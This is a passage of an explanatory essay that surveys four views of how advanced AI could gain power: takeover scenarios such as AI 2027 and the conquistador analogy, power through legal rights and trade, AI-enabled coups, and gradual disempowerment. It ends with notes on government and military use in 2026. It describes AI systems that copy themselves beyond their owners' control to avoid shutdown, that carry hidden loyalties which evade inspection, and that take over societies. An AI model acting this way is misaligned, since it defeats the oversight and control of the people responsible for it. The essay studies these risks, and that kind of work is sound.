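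The grades are much weaker evidence about the later steps. They cover measures such as AI performance and company revenue, while the scenario's special economic zones and automated armies would still be in the future even if it were exactly on schedule. AI improving at the predicted rate also doesn't show that a president would agree to waive factory regulations for it.

### Small forces that took large societies

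In a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that AI might not need overwhelming strength to take over. He compared three European conquerors of the early sixteenth century. Each led a small force with little support from home. Their technology was better than their opponents', but in his view not vastly better.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage, was driven out of the city, and returned to conquer it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes against enemies with more cannons.

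Kokotajlo attributes these victories to technology and cunning. The Europeans had learned from earlier conquests when to make alliances and when they could get away with breaking them, while their opponents had never faced anything similar. He suggests that an AI system with a comparable advantage could advise one human faction, help it defeat the others and end up as the real ruler. The only technology it needed might be better software for drones, missile defences and propaganda. Kokotajlo stresses that he isn't a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

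One objection is that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a history textbook, judges that smallpox contributed as much to the fall of Tenochtitlán as military resources and strategy. Pizarro also arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had captured the emperor before smallpox became important, that it also killed Cortés's local allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. After the first criticisms, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he removed that limit after reading more of the history. Afonso is his best answer on disease but a weaker precedent for taking over a society, because Afonso wanted to hold ports rather than rule whole empires.

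Cortés's reliance on local allies is a bigger problem for the comparison. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many of these warriors resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists divisions within the empires among the causes that historians emphasise, along with Spanish boldness, guns and horses. The Spaniards won by leading a much larger revolt, then broke their treaties with the allies who had made it possible.

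This makes the precedent more relevant to *AI 2027*, where the AI also depends on people who expect to benefit. But a small force could win because the society was already divided and enough people were willing to help. If no faction needed AI systems badly enough to help them, the precedent would give much less reason to expect a takeover.

The conquests also took a long time to complete. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor within months of arriving, but the Spanish didn't fully control the region until 1572, forty years later. One of his puppet rulers escaped, started a rebellion and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. So control at the top can change hands decades before the rest of a society is subdued. The Incas had time to resist, but by then the Spanish held the capital.

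Early warning can help a society under threat. Dutch traders told the Japanese government about the American naval expedition of 1853 before it arrived. Japan had to open its ports, but the Americans didn't conquer it, and Japan later modernised its army. Cortés's opponents had no such warning of what he intended.

### The hard steps between an idea and a machine

Before *AI 2027* appeared, James Fodor criticised takeover stories by the AI-risk writers Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that the three writers concluded too readily that an intelligent system could conquer the world, and passed over how hard it would be to do research, make weapons and control large numbers of people.

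Fodor observed that the number of academic papers published each year had grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious acceleration in scientific progress. He thought many fields were limited by the data scientists could collect and by ideas that had to be developed first, so extra intelligence might not help much. He also gave examples of slow defence projects. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out.

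Fodor also doubted that a machine could gain followers. He saw no reason to expect people to give text on a screen the devotion that Napoleon and Genghis Khan won through personal presence and a record of victories. If the AI used a human leader as its public face, it would depend on that person. If it relied on bribes, governments could freeze its money.

*AI 2027* answers some of this criticism by describing an AI that doesn't need secrecy. Agent-5 doesn't have to hide a weapons laboratory or recruit a private army, because two governments give it factories and soldiers. Its influence comes from giving good advice, so generals don't have to like it. Fodor's argument is therefore much stronger against an isolated AI that must get everything in secret than against one backed by a powerful state.

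Even with state support, the technical work still has to be done. Agent-5 promises American commanders that it can match any new Chinese weapon within a few months. At Willow Run, Ford mass-produced the B-24, a bomber that another company had already designed and flown. The factory shows how quickly a country can make a known machine, but it isn't a precedent for inventing a new one that fast.

Inventing a machine usually takes experiments. Engineers have to test whether a new engine cracks after a thousand hours or a drone still flies in freezing rain, and simulations are only as accurate as the measurements they are based on. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about medicine and social policy.

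The AI Futures Project replies that future AI could learn more from each piece of evidence. Software needed over two decades to learn to drive a car well, but some teenagers can do it after ten or twenty hours of practice. Current AI is therefore far from any natural limit on learning speed, and nothing suggests that humans are at that limit. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, from which a more efficient learner might discover a great deal about people without running any experiments.

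That is a good answer to the claim that AI needs enormous amounts of data, but it is less convincing about time. A better scientist may need three experiments where others need a hundred, but if each one takes six months and depends on the previous result, the work still takes a year and a half. The teenager comparison also leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning how the physical world behaves.

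Another reply is that a superintelligence could choose among many possible technologies, and needs only one that depends mostly on thought and very little on testing. Cyberattacks are an obvious candidate, because software can test software. Alexander expects hacking to be among the first AI abilities to matter between states because it needs no laboratory or chemicals. The need for experiments would then push an AI-driven bid for power towards computers and existing weapons, but would not necessarily stop it.

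### When everyone else improves too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions whether the weapons would work more than whether AI could build them. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he accepts the scenario's rapid technical progress for the sake of argument but objects that only the leading AI seems to benefit from it. In the scenario, most diseases are curable by 2029, yet people can't protect themselves from a biological attack in 2030. Buterin thinks if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

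He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission of airborne infections by a factor of four, early warnings to infected people by three, and a modest strengthening of the immune system by 1.5. Together these would reduce it about eighteenfold, which he calculates is enough to stop even measles from spreading. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard to infect the world unnoticed.

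Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If everyone has excellent tools for finding security flaws, developers can fix their programs before release. A person facing a highly persuasive AI could use another AI to point out its tricks, and he notes that decision-makers would be the most important people to equip. These defences could help even without guaranteeing victory, because a powerful AI that already has most of what it wants might not risk an attack that could well fail.

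Buterin sets out three conditions that the argument depends on. Local authorities must run physical security independently of the leading AI, that AI mustn't be able to disable all their defences at once, and the AI mustn't control information so thoroughly that nobody tries to defend themselves. He acknowledges that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timetable in today's world, and that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else.

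Alexander had already given a reason to expect such a lead. He estimated that openly available AI models were a year or two behind the best private ones, and he expected an intelligence explosion to take about as long. When the leader's AI passed the human level, the public would have models only somewhat better than those of 2025. With Agent-4 making a year's progress each week, even a rival two months behind would be missing more than eight years of progress at the earlier rate.

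The scenario also has the second-strongest AI, which belongs to DeepCent, recognise what Agent-5 is doing and make a bargain with it against people, rather than play the role Buterin imagines. So Buterin's argument needs rival AIs that are nearly as strong as the leader and loyal to their users. He is right that *AI 2027* doesn't show why every defence would fail, and his criticism makes the final attack much less certain. It does less to undermine the earlier steps, where officials hand over authority without being attacked.

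### Which steps hold up

The scenario in which a company automates its own research holds up best against these criticisms. The company would need chips, electricity and at most the government's tacit permission, and rivals' defences could stop it only if they included a way to restrict its computing power. Fodor's argument about research is a reason to doubt the fiftyfold acceleration in *AI 2027*, but a much smaller speedup could still put a company well ahead.

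The argument about political influence also holds in a less extreme form. Officials already consult AI, and a system wouldn't need superhuman charm to become the adviser they rely on most. It is much harder to predict whether they would ignore a public warning that the system was working against them. The six-to-four vote is fictional but plausible, and the opposite result is plausible too.

Special economic zones are believable because governments already relax rules for projects they consider urgent. Converting factories within a year is much more doubtful, and getting novel weapons within months is the least believable step before the final attack. Better software for existing drones and missiles avoids much of this difficulty, though commanders would still have to install it and trust it.

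The attack depends on the AI having no capable opponent. If several countries had strong AI that remained loyal to them, Buterin's defences could make an attack too risky to try. But those defences would offer little protection if the governments responsible for them had already let one system run their armies.

A company or government could therefore gain lasting power from the early steps alone, without new weapons or a robot economy. But an AI system could not rule without human help until robots could maintain its power stations and replace its chips. Before then, it would need human workers, who could refuse to work.

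## The view that power would pass to AI systems through law and trade

An AI system that needs human workers could pay them instead of forcing them to work. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, expects AI systems to gain power mostly by asking for legal rights, taking jobs, selling services and buying what they want, much as ambitious people do now. Power would still move from people to AI, but the law would shape how it moved and what people kept.

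### Earning instead of seizing

Barnett starts from AI systems whose goals differ from their owners' but which are too weak to take over. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he expects such systems to appear within roughly a decade, before AI greatly surpasses people. Their owners could alter them or shut them down at any time, so the systems would have a reason to want independence. A system might copy itself to computers outside its owner's control, or try to persuade people to let it own property and sign contracts.

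His example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and is about as capable as a person. If it steals them, it risks being deactivated and getting no more. If it can legally earn money, it can take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. It can see that the job is the better plan without caring about people or the law.

Barnett thinks much stronger systems would mostly make the same choice. He expects many AI systems of similar strength to compete, which would make it hard for any one of them to take over, and he doubts that systems from different developers, trained for different work, would act together. He thinks even an AI that could take over would probably do better by trading, because war destroys things the winner wanted and the side that starts it might lose. An AI that could beat people easily would also gain little from doing so, since people that weak would be no threat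 to it. In such a world, people might have little influence but keep much of their property and investment income.

In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson argued in "Prefer Law to Values" that laws people share with AI would protect them better than shared values. Human trade already works partly this way. A woman can buy bread from a baker whose politics she detests, because each expects the police to deal with a theft. If developers can't be sure of an AI system's goals, it would help if the system had its own reasons to leave other people's property alone.

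Barnett predicts that governments will give AI systems legal rights and recommends that they do so. The prediction is more doubtful than the recommendation, because present law allows AI systems almost no such rights.

### What the law allows now

AI systems don't have legal personhood, so they can't own property, make contracts, sue or be sued. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that an AI system is the property of whoever creates it, however capable it is. The owner may copy, change or delete the system, and the police and courts would take the owner's side if it resisted. Nobody has to honour a bargain with it, and its owner may take whatever it earns.

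Some American states, including Idaho and Utah, have barred AI personhood by statute. Judges there couldn't grant it unless the legislature changed the law. Other states or countries could still allow it, and some might do so to attract business.

Corporations already have these rights without being human, and scholars dispute whether an AI could in effect run one. Some argue that a person could set up a company, bind it by its founding agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Others reply that company law doesn't permit this, or that courts and legislatures would soon stop it.

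A simpler arrangement, which raises no such dispute, would keep human directors in place and have them approve everything an AI recommends. They would remain legally responsible and could overrule the AI, so it would have power only as long as they deferred to it. They could keep deferring for a long time if the company was doing well.

For now, the law mainly affects who gets the money AI systems earn, and it gives that money to their owners. Without legal rights for AI, a boom in AI trade would therefore shift power to the companies that own the systems. Legal rights would redirect some of that power to the systems themselves, which would make sense only if the alternative were worse.

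### Why present law could lead to conflict

Salib and Goldstein think the alternative is worse. They use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to argue that current law pushes people and AI towards war.

The game has two players, "humans" and "AIs", each acting as a unit. The AIs have goals that differ somewhat from people's, and they can anticipate what people will do. They are moderately powerful, meaning strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but not strong enough to fight without risk.

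Each player can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Both would aim for a permanent victory, because an opponent who recovered could strike back. A player who ignores the other simply gets on with its own projects. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs:

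| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs expect humans to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If they expect humans to ignore them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same is true for humans. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by leaving one another alone.

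Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects the assumptions that a winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than defending, and that a war in which both sides attack wastes the most. Present law lets an AI company delete its AI, and the company has a reason to do so if the AI spends part of its effort on its own goals, because a more obedient replacement would be worth more. If the AI retaliates, most of the people it harms may have had no part in the decision to delete it.

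Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model therefore shows how conflict could arise but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It doesn't apply to a system that its owner can easily switch off, which is how they describe today's AI.

Threats of punishment wouldn't help much in this game, because an AI that expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. In the paper's example, when AIs obey humans who exploit them, this right raises the AIs' payoff from 0 to 1,500 and leaves the humans with 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and the humans prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone.

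If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could keep the peace. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and the humans would have to keep more than 3,000, but there would be only 3,999 to divide. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since every concession would leave humans worse off and humans could later take it back.

### What contracts would change

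Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. They don't think humans and AI systems could make an enforceable contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would control the courts or have destroyed them. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

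Without a court, each of these bargains is a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's example, an honest trade is worth 3 to each side, but someone who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5. If the other side can sue, cheating is worth only 2, so both do better by keeping their word. The AI needs property rights, or its owner could confiscate the computing time. It also needs the right to sue for damage, or its customers could get a better price by threatening to destroy it.

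Salib and Goldstein then combine the small game with the large one. In each round, the players can trade or attack, and an attack ends the game. A victory is worth 5,000 and a single trade only 3, but after 1,667 rounds of honest trade each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to keep trading for longer than that, neither gains by attacking.

War is still possible, because humans or AI systems that expect the other side to attack do better to attack too. Peace and war are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein would therefore rather grant the rights too early than too late. People who gave up profits to trade fairly with AI systems they could still dominate would show that they meant to cooperate.

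The result depends on patience more than the paper suggests. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones, and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. But with enough discounting, no number of rounds would be enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, well short of 5,000. A 0.1 percent chance in each round that trade will end for an unrelated reason has the same effect.

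These figures are only illustrative, and an AI might make thousands of trades a day, so the value lost from one trade to the next could be tiny. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has good reason to be impatient. The paper's main model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 however rich trade makes the other side, although in practice a richer side has more to steal.

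Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the general idea credible, but they concern groups with roughly similar abilities, each of which had something the other could use.

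### Whose property AI systems would respect

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* disputes the idea that AI systems would need to include people in their legal order. It is part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require the human residents to obey the mice, who make all the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They argue that the humans would predictably soon hold nearly all the real power, though nobody can say when or how the arrangement would end.

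Yudkowsky and Soares accept that several AI systems might agree to respect one another's property. They see no reason for the agreement to cover people who could offer little resistance. If a farmer takes eggs from his hens, his neighbours don't conclude that he will steal from them. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's workings to check for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trust. People couldn't safely take part in these arrangements, because they wouldn't be able to tell a fair design from a swindle.

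*The case for AI property rights*, by the blogger guive, gives the fullest reply. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human labour being valuable to AI systems, but guive argues that human property could be safe even after human labour became worthless. The other 49 American states could pass a constitutional amendment to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could win a civil war over Alaska's wealth of about $1 trillion. In guive's view, they don't seize it mainly because every other owner would then worry about losing their own property. People would stop investing, and the damage to the economy would far exceed the value of what was seized. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob people.

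This reply works only if AI systems think that what happens to people could happen to them. guive accepts that they might see themselves as a separate group, and thinks the danger is greatest if a separate, very powerful AI society suddenly confronts a human one. Tasmania's inhabitants faced a similar confrontation in the nineteenth century, when Europeans killed many of them in a brief war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. If many kinds of AI instead develop inside companies that also employ people, "humans against AIs" would be only one of many possible divisions. Denying rights to every AI system would make that division more obvious.

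The history is less reassuring than guive suggests. When the American government broke its treaties with the Cherokee and took their land, other tribes became less willing to negotiate, which guive considers a serious setback for the Americans. But the settlers kept trusting one another's property deeds, because they could see who was losing land and why, and didn't expect to be next. An AI system might reason the same way.

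The mice example goes too far in one respect, because people can negotiate, keep accounts and notice when someone has cheated them, and mice can't. In another of guive's examples, Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach. But if it did, it would have to answer to a government stronger than itself. The example shows that law can protect the weak from the strong as long as someone even stronger enforces it.

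### An actor stronger than the state

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that granting legal rights to an AI system wouldn't protect people if it could defeat every government with little loss to itself. Such a system wouldn't fear a war and might not need trade. But they argue that few systems would be that strong, because a system would have to win without destroying the things it wanted, and before people could destroy those things out of spite. They suggest preparing a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems much more than people.

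The likelihood of such a system depends largely on whether one AI could get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that a breakthrough would let a single AI dominate its competitors, or that several AIs would combine to build one successor. Barnett thinks AI systems will get better at cooperating only gradually, so people would see the danger growing.

At the start of 2026, guive put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5 to 10 percent. The estimate depends on how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress accelerates on its own, and guive thought past data gave this about an even chance. The final estimate is lower because an AI improving itself that quickly would have to do so without new chips or outside data. guive calls the data extremely noisy, and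 someone who trusted the faster forecasts would rely much less on property rights.

Even a system weaker than the state may break the law when it expects to get away with it. A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* compared Barnett's plan to handing money to burglars so they don't need to break in. Barnett answered that people also have conflicting aims and still mostly cooperate, because well-designed laws make cooperation beneficial. He thinks few AI systems would want to do harm for its own sake.

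The commenter replied that an AI might do harm simply because it was profitable. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them if it may own property, but it might get even more by secretly starting a pandemic and profiting from the aftermath. The commenter argued that people mostly don't look for such opportunities because they badly want to fit in with others, and that an AI may have no such wish. Rights do give courts something to take away, so an AI with money has more to fear from a fine than one that expects to be deleted anyway. Salib and Goldstein would add duties to the rights, including duties to disclose information to regulators and not to buy weapons or political influence. Deterrence would depend on the chance of detection, as it does for human criminals, but a single undetected crime by an AI could be far worse.

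### When real strength outruns legal rights

The peaceful route also requires the law to change as fast as AI systems' capabilities. Suppose a government lets AI systems keep a small share of what they earn, which suits everyone while they do clerical work. Three years later, they run most of the factories and write nearly all the software. They could now take far more than the law allows them, and they may expect newer models to replace them within months. A fair settlement would have to transfer a lot of wealth and authority very quickly, and the AI systems might not wait for it.

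People could break the bargain. If AI systems came to own most of the world's capital but had no vote, elected governments would be tempted to tax it away. Giving AI systems one vote per copy would soon leave human voters in a tiny minority, because software can copy itself. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AI. They note that foreign companies can't vote and still keep most of their profits, because a government that took everything would lose the trade. But foreign companies own a much smaller share of capital than AI systems would in this case.

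Barnett regards this as a real difficulty, and a stronger reason to expect sudden conflict than most of those he has argued against. He responds that institutions should be flexible enough to give a rising group a better deal before it sees rebellion as its only option. Salib and Goldstein would also slow the rise of AI systems by denying them any right to improve or copy themselves without oversight. Both proposals need time. Legislatures would have decades to adjust the terms if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, but only months in the scenario in *AI 2027*.

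### Buying everything lawfully

Trade can leave people worse off even if nobody breaks the law. Suppose a household pays 30 cents for a unit of electricity, and an AI business can earn two dollars with the same unit. The business offers the power station 60 cents. Both gain from the deal, and the household must match the price or do without. The same could happen with land, water and building materials. A household with shares in the power station could pay its bill from the dividends, but one that lived on wages might not be able to.

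Economists often answer such worries with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she would lose $500 in fees by doing it herself. Similarly, an AI might hire people to look after its servers and use its own chips for something more valuable.

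The argument from comparative advantage works if AI is short of something that people don't need, such as specialised chips, but fails if AI is short of energy, which people need to live. An AI that could do a job with less energy than a worker consumes would have no reason to hire the worker. Salib and Goldstein conclude that it would want to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". It might not need to seize the supply if it could outbid people for it. Even if comparative advantage makes some trade worthwhile, the wage may not cover food and heating.

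They also offer some grounds for optimism. A very capable AI might build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage. Chips would then be the limit again, and human labour would be worth buying. In the meantime, high energy prices would encourage people to build power stations, but that could take ten years, and households need heating sooner.

Property rights alone would protect only people who already own something. guive expects people to live as owners once their labour is obsolete, which fits a family with investments better than one in debt. For everyone else, the peaceful route would require the government to tax the new wealth and share it out. AI systems and their human business partners would have strong reasons to lobby against the tax, and by then they might be funding most of the government's work.

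## The view that AI removes the human cooperation on which checks depend

A government that gets most of its money from AI businesses needs its citizens less. On the last of the four views, this is the main danger, and it arises even if AI systems never own anything or want power for themselves. Suppose a president orders the army to close parliament. A court can declare the order illegal, but it has no troops to enforce the ruling. The ruling works only if officers refuse to march, clerks refuse to process the arrests, and enough other people stop work until the president gives in. If AI did all these jobs, nobody would be in a position to refuse, even though the constitution and the ruling would be the same.

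### How much help a coup needs

Tom Davidson studies this danger at Forethought, a research organisation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that a coup depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. Few soldiers want to shoot their comrades, so most side with whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the army is behind them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. If this works, a tenth of the army can prevail, because the rest never find out how many of them opposed the coup.

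After a coup, the new rulers still need cooperation to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it gave up power. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be too, so a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would get little help from them. Davidson thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but less so against executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks one by one. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela.

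### A sudden seizure of power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could let a small group seize a state, even an established democracy. They assume AI better than the top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, which is far beyond what existed when they wrote.

AI could be openly loyal to one leader. In one hypothetical scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI that puts the leader first would remove the check provided by their duty to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson thinks current American law might allow the government to program such robots simply to follow the president. Strikes would also lose their force if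 the government could replace the strikers with software.

AI could also have a secret loyalty. It would appear to serve the army or ministry that bought it but would really serve someone else, most likely an executive at the company that made it. If AI did most of the company's research, the executive could have each generation of systems build the same loyalty into the next without any employee noticing. Civilian control of the armed forces would then fail, because ministers would be giving orders to an army that answered to someone outside the government. Testing before purchase would also fail to catch the loyalty if the company's AI was much better than the inspectors'. Davidson and his colleagues say that such hidden aims were still basic and easy to find in 2025.

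The other danger is that a few people have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. Legislators, judges, journalists and opposition parties can restrain a leader only if they can work out what the leader is doing and respond in time. A president whose AI could find every weakness in the constitution would have a large advantage over an opposition with ordinary lawyers, without breaking the law. The separation of powers would still exist legally, but the executive would be far more capable than the other branches. Exclusive access could also help a group break into an army's AI systems or build a military force of its own.

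Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". He gave no date and didn't base the estimate on any measured frequency. He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligence and that their leaders would want somewhat more influence. He was less sure that anyone would take an egregious step, such as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. Giving each of these a 40 percent chance yields 16 percent, which he treated as roughly in line with his answer. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a company or a president might attempt a coup.

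### A gradual loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their coauthors set out a version of this view that doesn't require anyone to plot anything. They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

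American workers receive about 60 percent of national output as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, more of the money would go to recipients other than workers, and companies would produce more for those recipients.

Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it after they were gone. AI systems could also test millions of songs, stories and political messages to find the ones that hold attention best. People have slowly learned to distrust spam and crude propaganda, but they might not learn to resist this material fast enough.

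States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and his coauthors argue that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights, since they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy within two generations. As a warning, they cite the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public heavily, so it has less reason to listen to them.

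Competition makes these changes hard for both firms and states to refuse. A government that keeps people in its military planning may fear a rival that uses AI instead.

A hypothetical example shows how a loss of wages could lead to a loss of political influence. A country's government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent. Over ten years, AI takes over most of the work and doubles national income.

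| Billions a year | Before AI | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 6 | 27 |
| Total tax | 24 | 33 |

Workers' share of government revenue has fallen from three quarters to less than a fifth, but the finance ministry sees no emergency because the government is richer than before. A party proposes doubling the tax on profits to pay for retraining and support for the unemployed. The AI companies threaten to move their data centres abroad, and the government drops the plan because it needs their tax revenue. Without retraining, more people lose their jobs and wages fall again. The next proposal is less likely to pass than the first, even though everyone still has a vote.

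The example depends on voters waiting too long. If they had raised the tax on profits in the first year, when taxes on wages still funded most of the state, the companies' threat would have been much weaker. The outcome would also be different if every citizen held shares in the companies through a public fund, because the profits would support households and give them some influence. Income from a single source does not always destroy democracy, either. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built while a state needed its citizens can survive a change in where its money comes from. AI would be a harder test, because Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and hospitals.

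Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He points out that the feedbacks in Kulveit and his coauthors' account all make matters worse. The account leaves out opposition that would slow or reverse the process, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. People also act on what they expect. Customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail, and workers who expect to lose their jobs might strike or change governments years before AI could replace them.

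That is a good criticism of the idea that people would drift into powerlessness without noticing, but it doesn't show that their resistance would succeed. Kulveit and his coauthors consider this resistance but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. The outcome would depend heavily on timing, since a strike is powerful only while employers still need the strikers.

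### How the routes could combine

Hadshar, who wrote about AI-enabled coups with two others, has since argued that a coup is only part of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* sets out her three routes by which a few people could end up making all the important decisions. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to take over an existing institution. In the second, a group becomes so rich that it can buy influence over governments or ignore them. She calls the third epistemic interference, meaning that most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests.

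She worries most about these risks combining. Great wealth makes it easier to gain political influence and prepare a power grab, and people who can't tell what is going on are less likely to stop either. In a podcast with 80,000 Hours, she imagined an America that still held elections. Parties would use AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates, who would compete over how much money to hand out, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. Voters might go along with this because they were getting richer.

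Hadshar's prediction depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. She said that if AI stayed at its current level, she would expect only the moderate concentration of power that large companies already have. She also lists developments that could keep power spread out, such as many companies building equally good systems or competition giving the public access to nearly the best ones.

### Government and military use in 2026

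Governments already use the most capable models widely, mostly to help staff. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal AI portal, with Google's Gemini. The portal was meant for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a commentary hostile to the project. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was adding xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

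Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local bodies outside the military use its Claude models, and that weekly use of the government version grew about eightfold between February and late October 2026. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that nobody has independently verified these figures. They show how many offices have begun to rely on a few suppliers, but not that governments have removed the human check, since a clerk who drafts letters with Claude can still refuse an illegal order.

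AI suppliers have set some of the limits. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is still fighting in court. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its models for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions or directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits resemble a soldier's refusal to follow an order, except that a company makes the decision. They last only as long as the contracts do, and a company can't enforce them unless it knows how the military uses its models.

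A December 2025 White House memorandum requires agencies to buy language models that are truthful and politically neutral, but a model could meet both requirements and still carry out an illegal order. The Pentagon issued contract templates for these requirements in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, the memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there.

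Congress has considered stricter rules. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the July headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include safeguards in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. In November, negotiators were still working on the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

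### AI that refuses illegal orders

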